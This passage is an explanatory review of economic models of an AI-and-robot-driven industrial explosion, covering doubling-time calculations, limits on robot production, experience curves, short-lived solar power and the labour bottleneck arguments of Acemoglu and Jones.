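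Davidson and Hadshar do not estimate how long the stage would last. They think companies could adopt AI direction quickly in principle, though regulation and workers' willingness to cooperate would affect the pace. If the tenfold increase took ten years, output would double every three years on average.

### A simple model of the build-up

Once machines can do all the work, the timing depends on how fast the automated sector grows and how much help it gets from the existing economy. Binder begins *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* with a model that contains only these two elements. Investors put a share i of existing output, Y, into automated factories every year. The factories reinvest everything they produce, so their capital K also grows by itself at a rate r:

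yearly change in K = rK + iY

If existing output stays constant and the automated sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (iY/r) × (e^(rt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. With a capital-output ratio of k, that requires capital worth kY. Setting K equal to kY and solving for t gives

t = (1/r) × ln(1 + rk/i)

Binder uses a capital-output ratio of 3, about the present American figure. Private investment in the United States is about 18% of GDP. The physical part of it, which is structures, equipment and housing, is about 13% of GDP, and he treats this as a rough upper limit on i. The table gives the years to the first doubling for several values of r and i.

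| Growth rate of the automated sector (r) | i = 13% | i = 1% | i = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.9 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 8.0 |

Because i appears inside a logarithm, even large changes in investment have a limited effect on when the doubling occurs. When r is 0.6, cutting investment by a factor of 130 delays it by eight years. A government that discouraged investment in robots without stopping it would therefore delay the doubling, but by much less than one might expect from the cut in spending.

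Later doublings are much faster than the first because the automated sector is too small to have much effect on total output during most of the first doubling. With r at 0.6 and i at 13%, output doubles after 4.5 years, again after 1.8 more and a third time after another 1.4. The intervals approach 1.2 years, the doubling time of the automated sector itself.

The 13% figure is optimistic, because much of today's investment replaces worn-out buildings and machines. If investors diverted all of it, the old economy would start to shrink. Diverting half would delay the first doubling by about a year. But the capital-output ratio of 3 is pessimistic for a sector that grows this fast. With full reinvestment and wear of about 0.05 a year, growth of 0.6 a year implies a ratio of about 1.5, which would bring the first doubling forward by a year. A ratio of 3 makes sense for comparisons with an economy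 like today's, which also needs houses and shops.

### The build-up industry by industry

The simple model assumes that the existing economy can turn any part of its investment into automated factories. In practice, a country can't quickly turn house builders and software firms into makers of machine tools. Binder therefore also calculates the transition for 71 American industries. He uses a less detailed version of his input-output data because the 398-industry version would take too long to solve.

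A hypothetical planner decides at each moment how much every industry should produce and which industries should get new capital. The planner faces these limits:

- No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, though it can leave equipment idle.
- Output has to cover what industries use up, what wears out and what people consume before any of it can go into expansion.
- The planner can't turn existing capital back into materials for new factories.
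- Consumption and net exports stay at their present levels, so living standards don't fall and the country can't import its way past a shortage.

Over a long enough period, the planner's goal makes little difference to what the economy should build for most of that time. A planner who ultimately wants shoes should first build machines and power plants, expand them at the maximum growth rate, and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem because a driver on a long journey can save time by taking a detour to reach a motorway.

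Machinery and basic metals double within months because they start out small compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes longer, and utilities, which supply electricity and gas, are the slowest of the important industries. Energy is already a large part of the economy, so there is less room to expand it by taking resources from elsewhere, and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities to measure overall progress because every industry needs energy, and extra machines add little without the power to run them.

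The table shows how many years utilities take to reach 2, 4 and 8 times their present output, assuming full automation at the start and no construction lags.

| Scenario | Maximum growth rate | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free machine labour, current plant use | 0.57 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Cost of robots and computing included, current plant use | 0.53 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
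| Same costs, emergency plant use | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The cost of machine labour again makes little difference, but running factories around the clock has a large effect. In all three scenarios, the third doubling takes between 1.1 and 1.5 years, close to the doubling time at the maximum growth rate. By then the economy has mostly acquired the right mix of industries.

At current plant use, the simple formula gives 4.9 years for the first doubling, fairly close to the detailed model's 4.3. At emergency use, the formula gives 4.0 years and the detailed model gives 2.4. The formula probably overstates the time at emergency use because it holds the old economy's output constant, whereas longer hours would also let existing factories make more machines from the first day.

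Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for parts would hardly speed up the first doubling. The United States has about $50 trillion of these assets, mostly in housing, offices, shops and health care. When Binder allows the planner to reuse them, the first doubling comes at most a few months earlier, even if demolition wastes nothing. People are still using most of them, and a house contains little that a machine factory needs.

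### Construction lags and saving

The times in the table assume that a power plant can start running as soon as someone has paid for it. Binder next adds a delay before any new capital produces anything. With emergency plant use, a delay of half a year moves the first doubling of energy from 2.4 to 4.1 years, and a delay of one year moves it to 5.6 years. He expects the delay to average 0.3 to 0.5 years.

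The delay is more than three times as long as the lag that causes it. In an economy that already has the right mix of industries, a lag lengthens the doubling time by less than the lag itself. The first doubling of energy is probably delayed more because it needs several rounds of construction, each of which has to wait for the one before. Manufacturers have to expand machine-tool factories, use the new tools to build equipment factories, and then build enough power plants.

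People would also want to consume some of the new wealth. In the basic model, consumption never rises, so the share of output going into investment passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder acknowledges that no real economy would hold consumption down for so long, so he limits the savings rate while still keeping consumption of every good at or above today's level. The table combines these limits with construction lags. Each entry gives the years for the first doubling of energy, then the additional years for the second.

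| Maximum savings rate | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate tested | 2.4 + 1.4 | 4.1 + 1.9 | 5.6 + 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6 + 1.9 | 4.3 + 2.3 | 5.8 + 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 + 2.8 | 5.3 + 3.2 | 6.7 + more than 3.3 |

Raising the savings rate above about 70% doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Below that level, a lower savings rate delays both doublings. With a half-year lag, reducing the rate from 50% to 30% adds a year to the first doubling and almost another year to the second.

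Binder concludes that energy output would most plausibly double in four to five years. His August essay gives the same timing, with electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two. Both estimates depend on factories running at emergency levels and on people saving much more than they do now. Even the 30% savings rate is well above American private investment, which is 18% of GDP. With a savings rate of 20%, the first doubling takes almost six years before adding any construction lags. A country that kept its present savings rate and needed a year to build each factory would probably wait considerably longer than seven years.

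Binder's central path counts as slow under the four-year/one-year test if energy is used as a proxy for world output and a one-year doubling eventually follows. This is because the second doubling of energy takes well under four years and comes before the one-year doubling.

The calculation also leaves out the period before investors respond. Early construction would probably be slower too, while companies learned to use robots on building sites. But by the time full automation is possible, companies may already have built many of the machines and data centres it requires. Binder doesn't estimate either effect.

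It is also generous to assume a planner who knows the best path. In a market, investors would have to discover it by bidding for scarce machinery and construction workers. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, which would encourage owners of idle factories to reopen them. More people might go to work in factories while the boom lasted. In the first year or two, machines could therefore be expensive and workers scarce, with little sign yet of abundance.

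### How many robots could factories make?

In the emergency scenario, Binder's economy has more than 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Today's factories make very few robots that could do general human work. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate output in 2025 for Epoch AI:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly production |
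|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Other trackers estimate that 13,000 to 18,000 humanoid robots were shipped in 2025, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Bank of America's estimate, the highest of these, is up from 2,500 the year before. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree shipped more than 5,500, and its rival AgiBot had made 10,000 in total by the end of March 2026. Production in the United States was far smaller. Figure AI had built about 350 of its latest model by April, and by July Tesla had not reported any robots from its new production line.

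Few of these machines replace workers. Unitree sold 70–74% of its 2025 humanoids to universities and research institutions and only about 9% for industrial use. In one of the best-documented factory trials, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It worked for about 1,250 hours, or roughly a sixth of the hours in that period, whereas estimates of robot payback usually assume work around the clock. The six-month doubling time for humanoids therefore mostly reflects demand from researchers, and Denain and Rivière doubt it will continue unchanged.

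They also ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Wars provide some evidence. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. Across the most comparable cases, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. That would give doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established products such as robotic arms.

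Building new factories would cause the first delay. It takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in Western countries, though converting a car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, employing 40,000 to 120,000 workers in total.

The main shortage would be of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year, around 30 times the 2025 output. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, which would use up much of that gain.

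If demand surges at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year, Denain and Rivière consider output of 1.5–3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million plausible. They expect more than 15 million only if things go unusually well. Binder cites their work for a range of 5–15 million, but that is how many humanoids the supply of reducers could support.

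These are yearly production rates, while Binder gives the total number of robots. To compare them, suppose production grows by a constant percentage each year from the end of 2027 through 2031. At the clearly achievable rates, factories would build 4–8 million robots in those four years, and at the plausible rates they would build 13–28 million. Binder's 20 million is therefore possible but would require the supply chain to expand rapidly. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the factories, so the later figures could be higher if robots helped build other robots.

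Ordinary market forecasts are much lower. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2024 that manufacturers would ship 1.4 million humanoids a year by 2035, while Denain and Rivière consider a higher number clearly achievable by 2030. The forecasts differ mostly because they make different assumptions about demand. Goldman Sachs estimated how many robots companies would buy as the technology gradually improved, while Denain and Rivière assume a robot that can already do most manual jobs.

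## How doubling times could shorten as technology improves

With fixed technology, an automated economy eventually grows at a constant rate, because copying a machine always takes the same materials and the same amount of work. The doubling time gets shorter only if machines become cheaper to make. Trammell and Korinek distinguish AI's effect on technology from its effect on production, where automation raises the growth rate by letting machines copy themselves. Automating research would speed up growth further by letting machines improve themselves, but it might not transform the economy on its own.

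Binder's estimate of about one doubling a year leaves out new technology. But he argues that within a few doublings, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and their inventions would change production even more than automation had.

### Experience curves

An experience curve shows how a product's unit cost falls as manufacturers make more of it. According to *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), Wright first described the pattern in 1936, in the production of aeroplanes. The usual equation, known as Wright's law, is

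cost = a · X^(−α)

where X is cumulative production (the number of units ever made), a is the cost of the first unit and α measures how quickly the cost falls. Engineers also use the equation for products that nobody has yet made in quantity. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, applies it to magnets and lasers for fusion plants.

Each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), called the learning rate. The cost halves after 1/α doublings. If α is one third, each doubling lowers the cost by 21%, and three doublings halve it.

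Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so in *The Industrial Explosion* they collect figures from other industries. The last column converts their figures into learning rates.

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Cost reduction per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
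| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its raw data. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared productivity with research effort, not with production. Using them here assumes that research grows as fast as the number of machines, which is plausible if AI systems do the research.

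Davidson and Hadshar infer that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Their range leaves out the slowest industries in the table, which need ten doublings.

Even free robots and computing would raise Binder's growth rate only slightly. Doubling it would also require much cheaper machine tools, steel mills and power plants. Manufacturers have been making these for a long time, so doubling their cumulative production takes far more output than doubling that of humanoid robots. The whole-economy figure of three doublings therefore seems a better guide than the figure for robots.

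### How quickly the doublings would speed up

Suppose an automated economy starts with a doubling time of one year, and its growth rate doubles each time the economy has doubled three times. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the next three take three months each. Nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years. Each group of three takes half as long as the one before, so even an infinite number of doublings would take only six years.

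| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for nine doublings | Length of the tenth doubling | Limit of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 3 | 5.25 years | 6.5 weeks | 6 years |
| 5 | 7 years | 6 months | 10 years |
| No improvement | 9 years | 1 year | none |

In the middle case, if machines got cheaper continuously instead of in steps, nine doublings would take 3.8 years and the whole infinite series would take 4.3 years. This is hyperbolic growth, the pattern that Roodman fitted to world history. His estimate implies that the growth rate doubles with every 1.8 doublings of output.

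The series can't continue to its limit, because machines take time to build and the Earth's energy supply is finite. With three doublings per halving of cost, the twelve or so doublings of energy use that sunlight allows would take 5.6 years, and the last three would take 6.5 weeks each. If doublings could never take less than six months, the same growth would take 7.5 years. A minimum doubling time shorter than six weeks would make no difference, because the economy would be using all the available sunlight before doublings became that short.

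Davidson and Hadshar reach much shorter doubling times by counting robots. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots using 100 watts each. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far, so this would be a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. If the cost halves every three doublings, the doubling time would fall a thousandfold, from a year to a few hours. If it halves every five, the doubling time would fall to a few days, and if it halves every ten, the slowest rate in their table, to about six and a half weeks.

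But factories and power plants already exist in large numbers, so they can't double 30 times on Earth. If their cost determines the growth rate, about twelve doublings are possible before the energy runs out. If that cost halves every three doublings, the doubling time would fall to about three weeks by the end.

Delays also become more important as machines get cheaper. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* (2026), from Binder's series, shows that once a construction lag is longer than the doubling time, even large improvements in efficiency speed up growth only slightly. Suppose the doubling time without a lag is one year, and new machines take three months to start work. Making machines eight times cheaper would then give a doubling time of three months, compared with six and a half weeks if there were no lag. Making them 64 times cheaper would give five weeks, compared with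 six days without the lag.

### How short could a doubling become?

Researchers have estimated the shortest possible doubling time in several ways. The table begins with estimates that use existing technology and ends with the most speculative.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | How much of the technology exists |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 production methods, fully automated | About a year | All of it except robots and AI that can do every job |
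| Existing and older methods, rearranged for machines | 4–8 months | Mostly methods that factories have used, plus untested savings on equipment |
| Factories one-fifth of normal size | About 5 weeks | The individual processes, but not a complete miniature economy |
| Short-lived solar power | 10 days to a month, for energy only | Many components, but some only in laboratories |
| Machines that copy themselves like small animals | Days to weeks | The animals, but no comparable machines |
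| Nanotechnology | Possibly several days, for energy only | None of the complete system |

### Existing methods, rearranged for machines

Today's factories save labour because workers are expensive, and they use durable equipment because interest rates are low. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap, and capital invested elsewhere could double every year. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, Binder calculates how much faster such an economy could grow if its production methods suited these conditions. He starts from a growth rate of 0.68, which assumes emergency plant use and construction as fast as today's quickest projects.

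Binder is most confident about removing what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This raises the growth rate to 0.88 and shortens the doubling time from about a year to nine and a half months.

Better management adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of this gap comes from things AI could improve, such as management and workers' education. The rest comes from location, pricing and measurement error. Some of the improvement would also save labour, which is already cheap in an automated economy. Binder's result casts doubt on Davidson and Hadshar's assumption that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

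Cheaper, less durable equipment could help more. If an economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. The machine does nearly all its work when it is a negligible part of the economy, so a cheaper machine that wears out sooner is a better investment. Binder uses estimates from Anthropic's AI model Claude to set limits on how far each type of equipment could change. No measurements support these limits, and he isn't sure that engineers could reach them.

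Factories could also use more automated labour and less equipment, because robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8% of today's wage. In Binder's model, half of all industries respond by more than halving their production equipment per unit of output. The model relies on studies of small wage changes, so applying it to a 92% fall is risky. All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 per year, or a doubling time of six and a half months.

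Older statistics suggest that industry can use less capital per unit of output. Binder calculates that the American economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Over that time, firms raised output per worker by installing more machinery, which also raised this ratio. If robots were cheap, a 1947 steel mill that employed fifty workers might be more useful than a 2017 mill that employed five but needed far more equipment.

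For each of 97 goods, Binder's model therefore uses the cheapest production method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. The growth rate is 1.12 per year when he uses only the goods he can compare most reliably, in units such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removes what human workers need. It is 1.69–1.84 per year when he uses all 97 goods and assumes better management and less durable equipment. His central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

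This is the best-supported estimate below a year because most of it rests on methods that have worked at full scale. But it includes no adjustment for consumption, and Binder has not recalculated the cost of depleting natural resources. It also depends on the energy supply. If there were no construction lags and the economy no longer had to supply what human workers need, the maximum growth rate would be 1.15 per year with today's mostly fossil energy. If present-day solar panels supplied all the energy, the rate would be 0.48 and the economy would take 1.4 years to double. Doubling every four to eight months would therefore require either burning fossil fuels on a huge scale or finding an energy source that can copy itself faster than those panels.

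### Solar power that lasts only a year

Large silicon solar installations currently have an energy payback time of about a year, but much of a panel's mass only helps it survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designs a panel that lasts a single year, made of plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the iron rust, would supply power at night.

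The system, with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, takes 0.90 megajoules to build per watt of average power. One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the payback time is 10.4 days. Panels account for only about a sixth of the 0.90 megajoules, while cables, converters and pylons account for almost two-thirds.

This leaves out the energy needed to build the factories that make the system. That energy hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, because a factory spreads it over many years of output. But in an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average factory is less than three weeks old and has made very little. Including this energy raises the payback time to about 19 days, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories increase the doubling time to 16 days.

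Binder's other designs, which have no batteries or no long transmission lines, take 9 to 23 days to double. Even if materials spend up to twelve days in transit at every step, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. The system with batteries and a long transmission line would double in 32 days if factories needed as much capital as today's and there were no delays.

Parts of this design are unproven. The perovskite cells work in laboratories, but nobody makes them on the necessary scale. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, and tests have run for only hundreds of hours. The size and construction time of the factories are Claude's estimates. The result is therefore a rough limit on how fast energy production could grow, and the whole economy would probably grow more slowly. In Binder's model of today's industries, even free energy raises the maximum growth rate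 only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

Growth at this speed also couldn't last long on Earth. Covering all the land with such panels would generate about 6,000 terawatts, compared with the roughly 18 terawatts the world uses now. Growing from 18 to 6,000 would take a little over eight doublings, or about four and a half months at 16 days each. Known reserves of two ingredients, caesium and iodine, would run out after two or three doublings, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

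### Organisms and very small machines

Only organisms already copy themselves this fast. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar consider them too simple to be a guide to building complex machines, and prefer to compare machines with animals that have brains. In warm conditions, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double roughly every day. A rat population can double in about six weeks in good conditions. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman also uses biological growth to argue that forecasting an economy that doubles every few months could be conservative.

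The comparison shows that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves in days, but not that an industrial economy could do so. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, whereas an economy has to produce its own inputs. Algae can grow from sunlight and double in a few hours, but they can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that self-copying machines could switch at some point from multiplying to building larger, more complex machines under the direction of AI. Nobody has shown how to make such machines, and AI systems can't program fruit flies to do the building.

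Organisms grow quickly partly because they are small, which gives them more surface for absorbing materials per gram of mass. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* applied the same idea to factories. Many industrial processes run five times as fast when everything is five times smaller, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The reader estimated that a miniature economy could double in about five weeks. Each product would have only 1/125 of its normal mass, so some of the small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones.

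Nanotechnology is the limiting case. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes the last phase of an industrial explosion as atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would build things atom by atom. Binder points out that these machines would still need to store energy overnight and move it around, so he expects energy production to take weeks to double in most cases. If nanomachines did everything locally, without transmission lines, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. These limits apply only to energy production, and no one has built machines that could test them.

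### Would costs fall fast enough?

Experience curves may not hold at these speeds. The data come from industries that grew over decades, and the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Costs in those industries might have fallen because firms made more of a product, or because scientists and engineers had more time to improve it.

Past data can rarely distinguish these explanations. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that if production grows exponentially, cost can follow both Wright's law and a steady decline over time. Irregular production would help to separate the two, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that cumulative production is usually smooth even when yearly production is not. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tests both explanations, using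 three models in which solar costs depend on the amount installed and one in which they depend on time.

How quickly an automated economy speeds up depends heavily on whether machines get cheaper because more are produced or because time passes. Suppose cumulative production of machines has doubled every six years and their cost has halved every 18. The cost may have halved because production doubled three times or because 18 years passed. An economy that starts by doubling every year would complete nine doublings in 3.8 years if production was the cause, but would take 7.7 years if time was. AI researchers could shorten the 18 years by working faster than people, but some experiments, such as testing whether a battery lasts a year, take a fixed amount of time.

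How fast costs fall also depends on whose production counts towards learning. If every country learns from the whole world's experience, a single automated country has to expand a great deal to lower costs. For example, if it had made a tenth of all the machines ever produced and other countries made no more, its own cumulative production would have to grow 11-fold, or almost three and a half doublings, to double the world total.

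Complex goods may also limit growth before energy does. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with solar power, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains. An advanced chip currently takes about 90 days to make. In an economy that doubled every 16 days, factories would have to start about 49 times as many chips as they finished each day. Binder assumes that AI could shorten production to about 30 days, which would reduce the ratio to less than four. That seems manageable, but cheaper energy would do little to help factories make chips three times as fast.

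## Checking what could slow or stop the doublings

An economy that keeps doubling soon needs far more of everything, so a single input that can't grow could end the doublings. Most objections to rapid growth are about such an input. The most important is human labour, and its effect depends on how much work still needs people and whether other workers can move into it.

### The last task in twenty

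Suppose each unit of output requires one unit of each of twenty tasks, and each task employs a twentieth of the workforce. Machines then become able to do nineteen of the tasks at almost no cost, but only people can do the last one.

If workers can't change jobs, output doesn't grow at all, because the people who do the last unautomated task can't do any more of it than before. If everyone moves to that task, output can grow 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. Binder uses the same ratio and expects engineers to have automated the remaining work by the time the economy has grown that much. If only half of the displaced workers can do the last task, output can grow 10.5-fold (3.4 doublings), and if only a tenth can, it can almost triple.

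In general, if people must do a fraction f of the work and everyone can move to that part, output can grow by a factor of 1/f. Each time f halves, output can double once more.

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, since producers can often use more of one thing to make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 for fixed proportions. At 1 or above, unlimited machine work would make total output unlimited even if human work stayed the same. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a 5% weight on the human task, output Y is given by

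1/Y = 0.95/M + 0.05/H

where M is the amount of machine work and H the amount of human work, both starting at 1. If no workers move, H stays at 1. As M grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 20. Output therefore tops out at 20-fold again, this time without anyone changing jobs. Getting close to that limit takes a great deal of machine work, because 20 times as much gives only 10-fold growth and 100 times as much gives 17-fold.

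Erdil and Besiroglu derive the limits for other elasticities. They are (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay put and (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) if workers and other resources all move to the tasks that machines can't do. For a human share of 5%, the results are:

| Elasticity between tasks | Limit if workers stay | Limit if all resources move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no growth | 20-fold (4.3 doublings) |
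| 0.3 | 3.6-fold (1.9 doublings) | 72-fold (6.2 doublings) |
| 0.5 | 20-fold (4.3 doublings) | 400-fold (8.6 doublings) |
| 0.7 | about 1,100-fold (10 doublings) | about 22,000-fold (14 doublings) |

Much of the dispute about bottlenecks is over which row is right. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. Replacing workers with machines within a task counts as substitution between capital and labour but not between tasks, so the elasticity between tasks is probably lower than Erdil and Besiroglu's range suggests.

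How long the doublings take also matters. A 20-fold increase in less than about 11 years would mean average growth of more than 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. Over 50 years, the same increase would mean average growth of only 6% a year.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the coming decade

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, gives one of the lowest estimates of how much AI will add to growth. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he estimates that it will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about a hundredth of a doubling.

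Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. For example, if AI lowered costs by 13% on 5% of all tasks, productivity would rise by 0.65%. His estimate assumes that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks within the decade and that savings will resemble those in existing studies. He thinks even his figure of 0.66% may be too high. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that most of the evidence comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and that tasks that depend heavily on context will be harder.

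Binder objects that Acemoglu's estimate essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel made different empirical choices and found a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Over ten years, that is a tenth of a doubling. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast of about 1.5% a year, or a fifth of a doubling over the decade.

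These disagreements are about how much work AI will take over by a given date. We can't use Acemoglu's formula to predict the effects of full automation, because it is accurate only for small changes. If machines did 95% of the work for free, the formula would give a productivity gain of 95%, or slightly less than one doubling, while the equation for Y above gives 20-fold growth.

### Jones's weak links

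Charles Jones accepts that machines may one day do everything people can, but expects growth to speed up slowly. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Jones attributes this to "weak links", the essential tasks that machines don't yet do. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert.

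Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% with their preferred value of 0.3. Mental work accounts for about a third of output, and an unlimited amount of it would raise output by half with an elasticity of 0.5, but by less than a fifth with 0.3.

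In these calculations, the displaced workers stay idle. If everything now spent on mental work could move to the remaining tasks, output would rise by almost 80%, or 0.8 doublings, with an elasticity of 0.3. Even then, automating every office job would produce less than one doubling, so a large increase in output would require robots as well.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. The slow version continues the pattern of American private business, where they estimate that machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. The fast version assumes that the whole economy progresses at the computer industry's rate. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the long-run trend,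 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

If machines can never do 5% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines eventually do every task, growth becomes explosive. In the slow version, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so we can't tell from past growth which one the economy is on.

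Their model can also be used to calculate how fast automation would have to be to reach a given growth rate. If capital's share of income is steady and other influences on productivity are ignored, income per person grows by 0.5% a year plus 1.43 times the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. In the slow version, that share initially shrinks by 1.7% a year. It would have to shrink by about 16% a year for income per person to grow by 30% a year, and by 38% a year for income per person to double every year.

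Windows on Theory suggests two rates at which the human share could fall. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every six months, and long tasks are rare enough, the share could fall by 75% a year. The post calls this assumption very aggressive, partly because it ignores the time firms take to adopt AI, and suggests that 9% may be more reasonable. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, a 9% fall gives growth of about 15% a year and a doubling time of just under five years. A 75% fall would imply growth far faster than factories could build the machines, so the speed of construction would limit growth instead.

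The historical rates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a method they call "heroic measurement". If automation in private business was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the estimate of machines' yearly lead over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

Those who expect explosive growth mostly dispute when automation will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in 2040 at 30% or more, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, because the author expects automation to come earlier. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their views on weak links.

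Several recent papers make the same condition more precise. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems doing AI research, progress slows if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly. Progress also requires AI systems to become cheaper to run, because a fixed number of automated researchers can't sustain exponential growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes another 2026 model, in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

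Checking the machines' work could be the last task left to people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that is essential human oversight prevents runaway growth. That may be true in the long run, but if human and machine work are needed in fixed proportions and workers can move freely into oversight, a human share of 1% still allows 100-fold growth, or 6.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, the economy would be transformed before oversight limited it. The limit would come much sooner if only a few experts could do the checking.

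Physical work may also be a lasting bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) follows the economist Pascual Restrepo in calling a task a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, does too. If computing power is finite, people may keep doing such tasks because automating them costs too much. With unlimited computing power, the paper's argument holds only if at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate.

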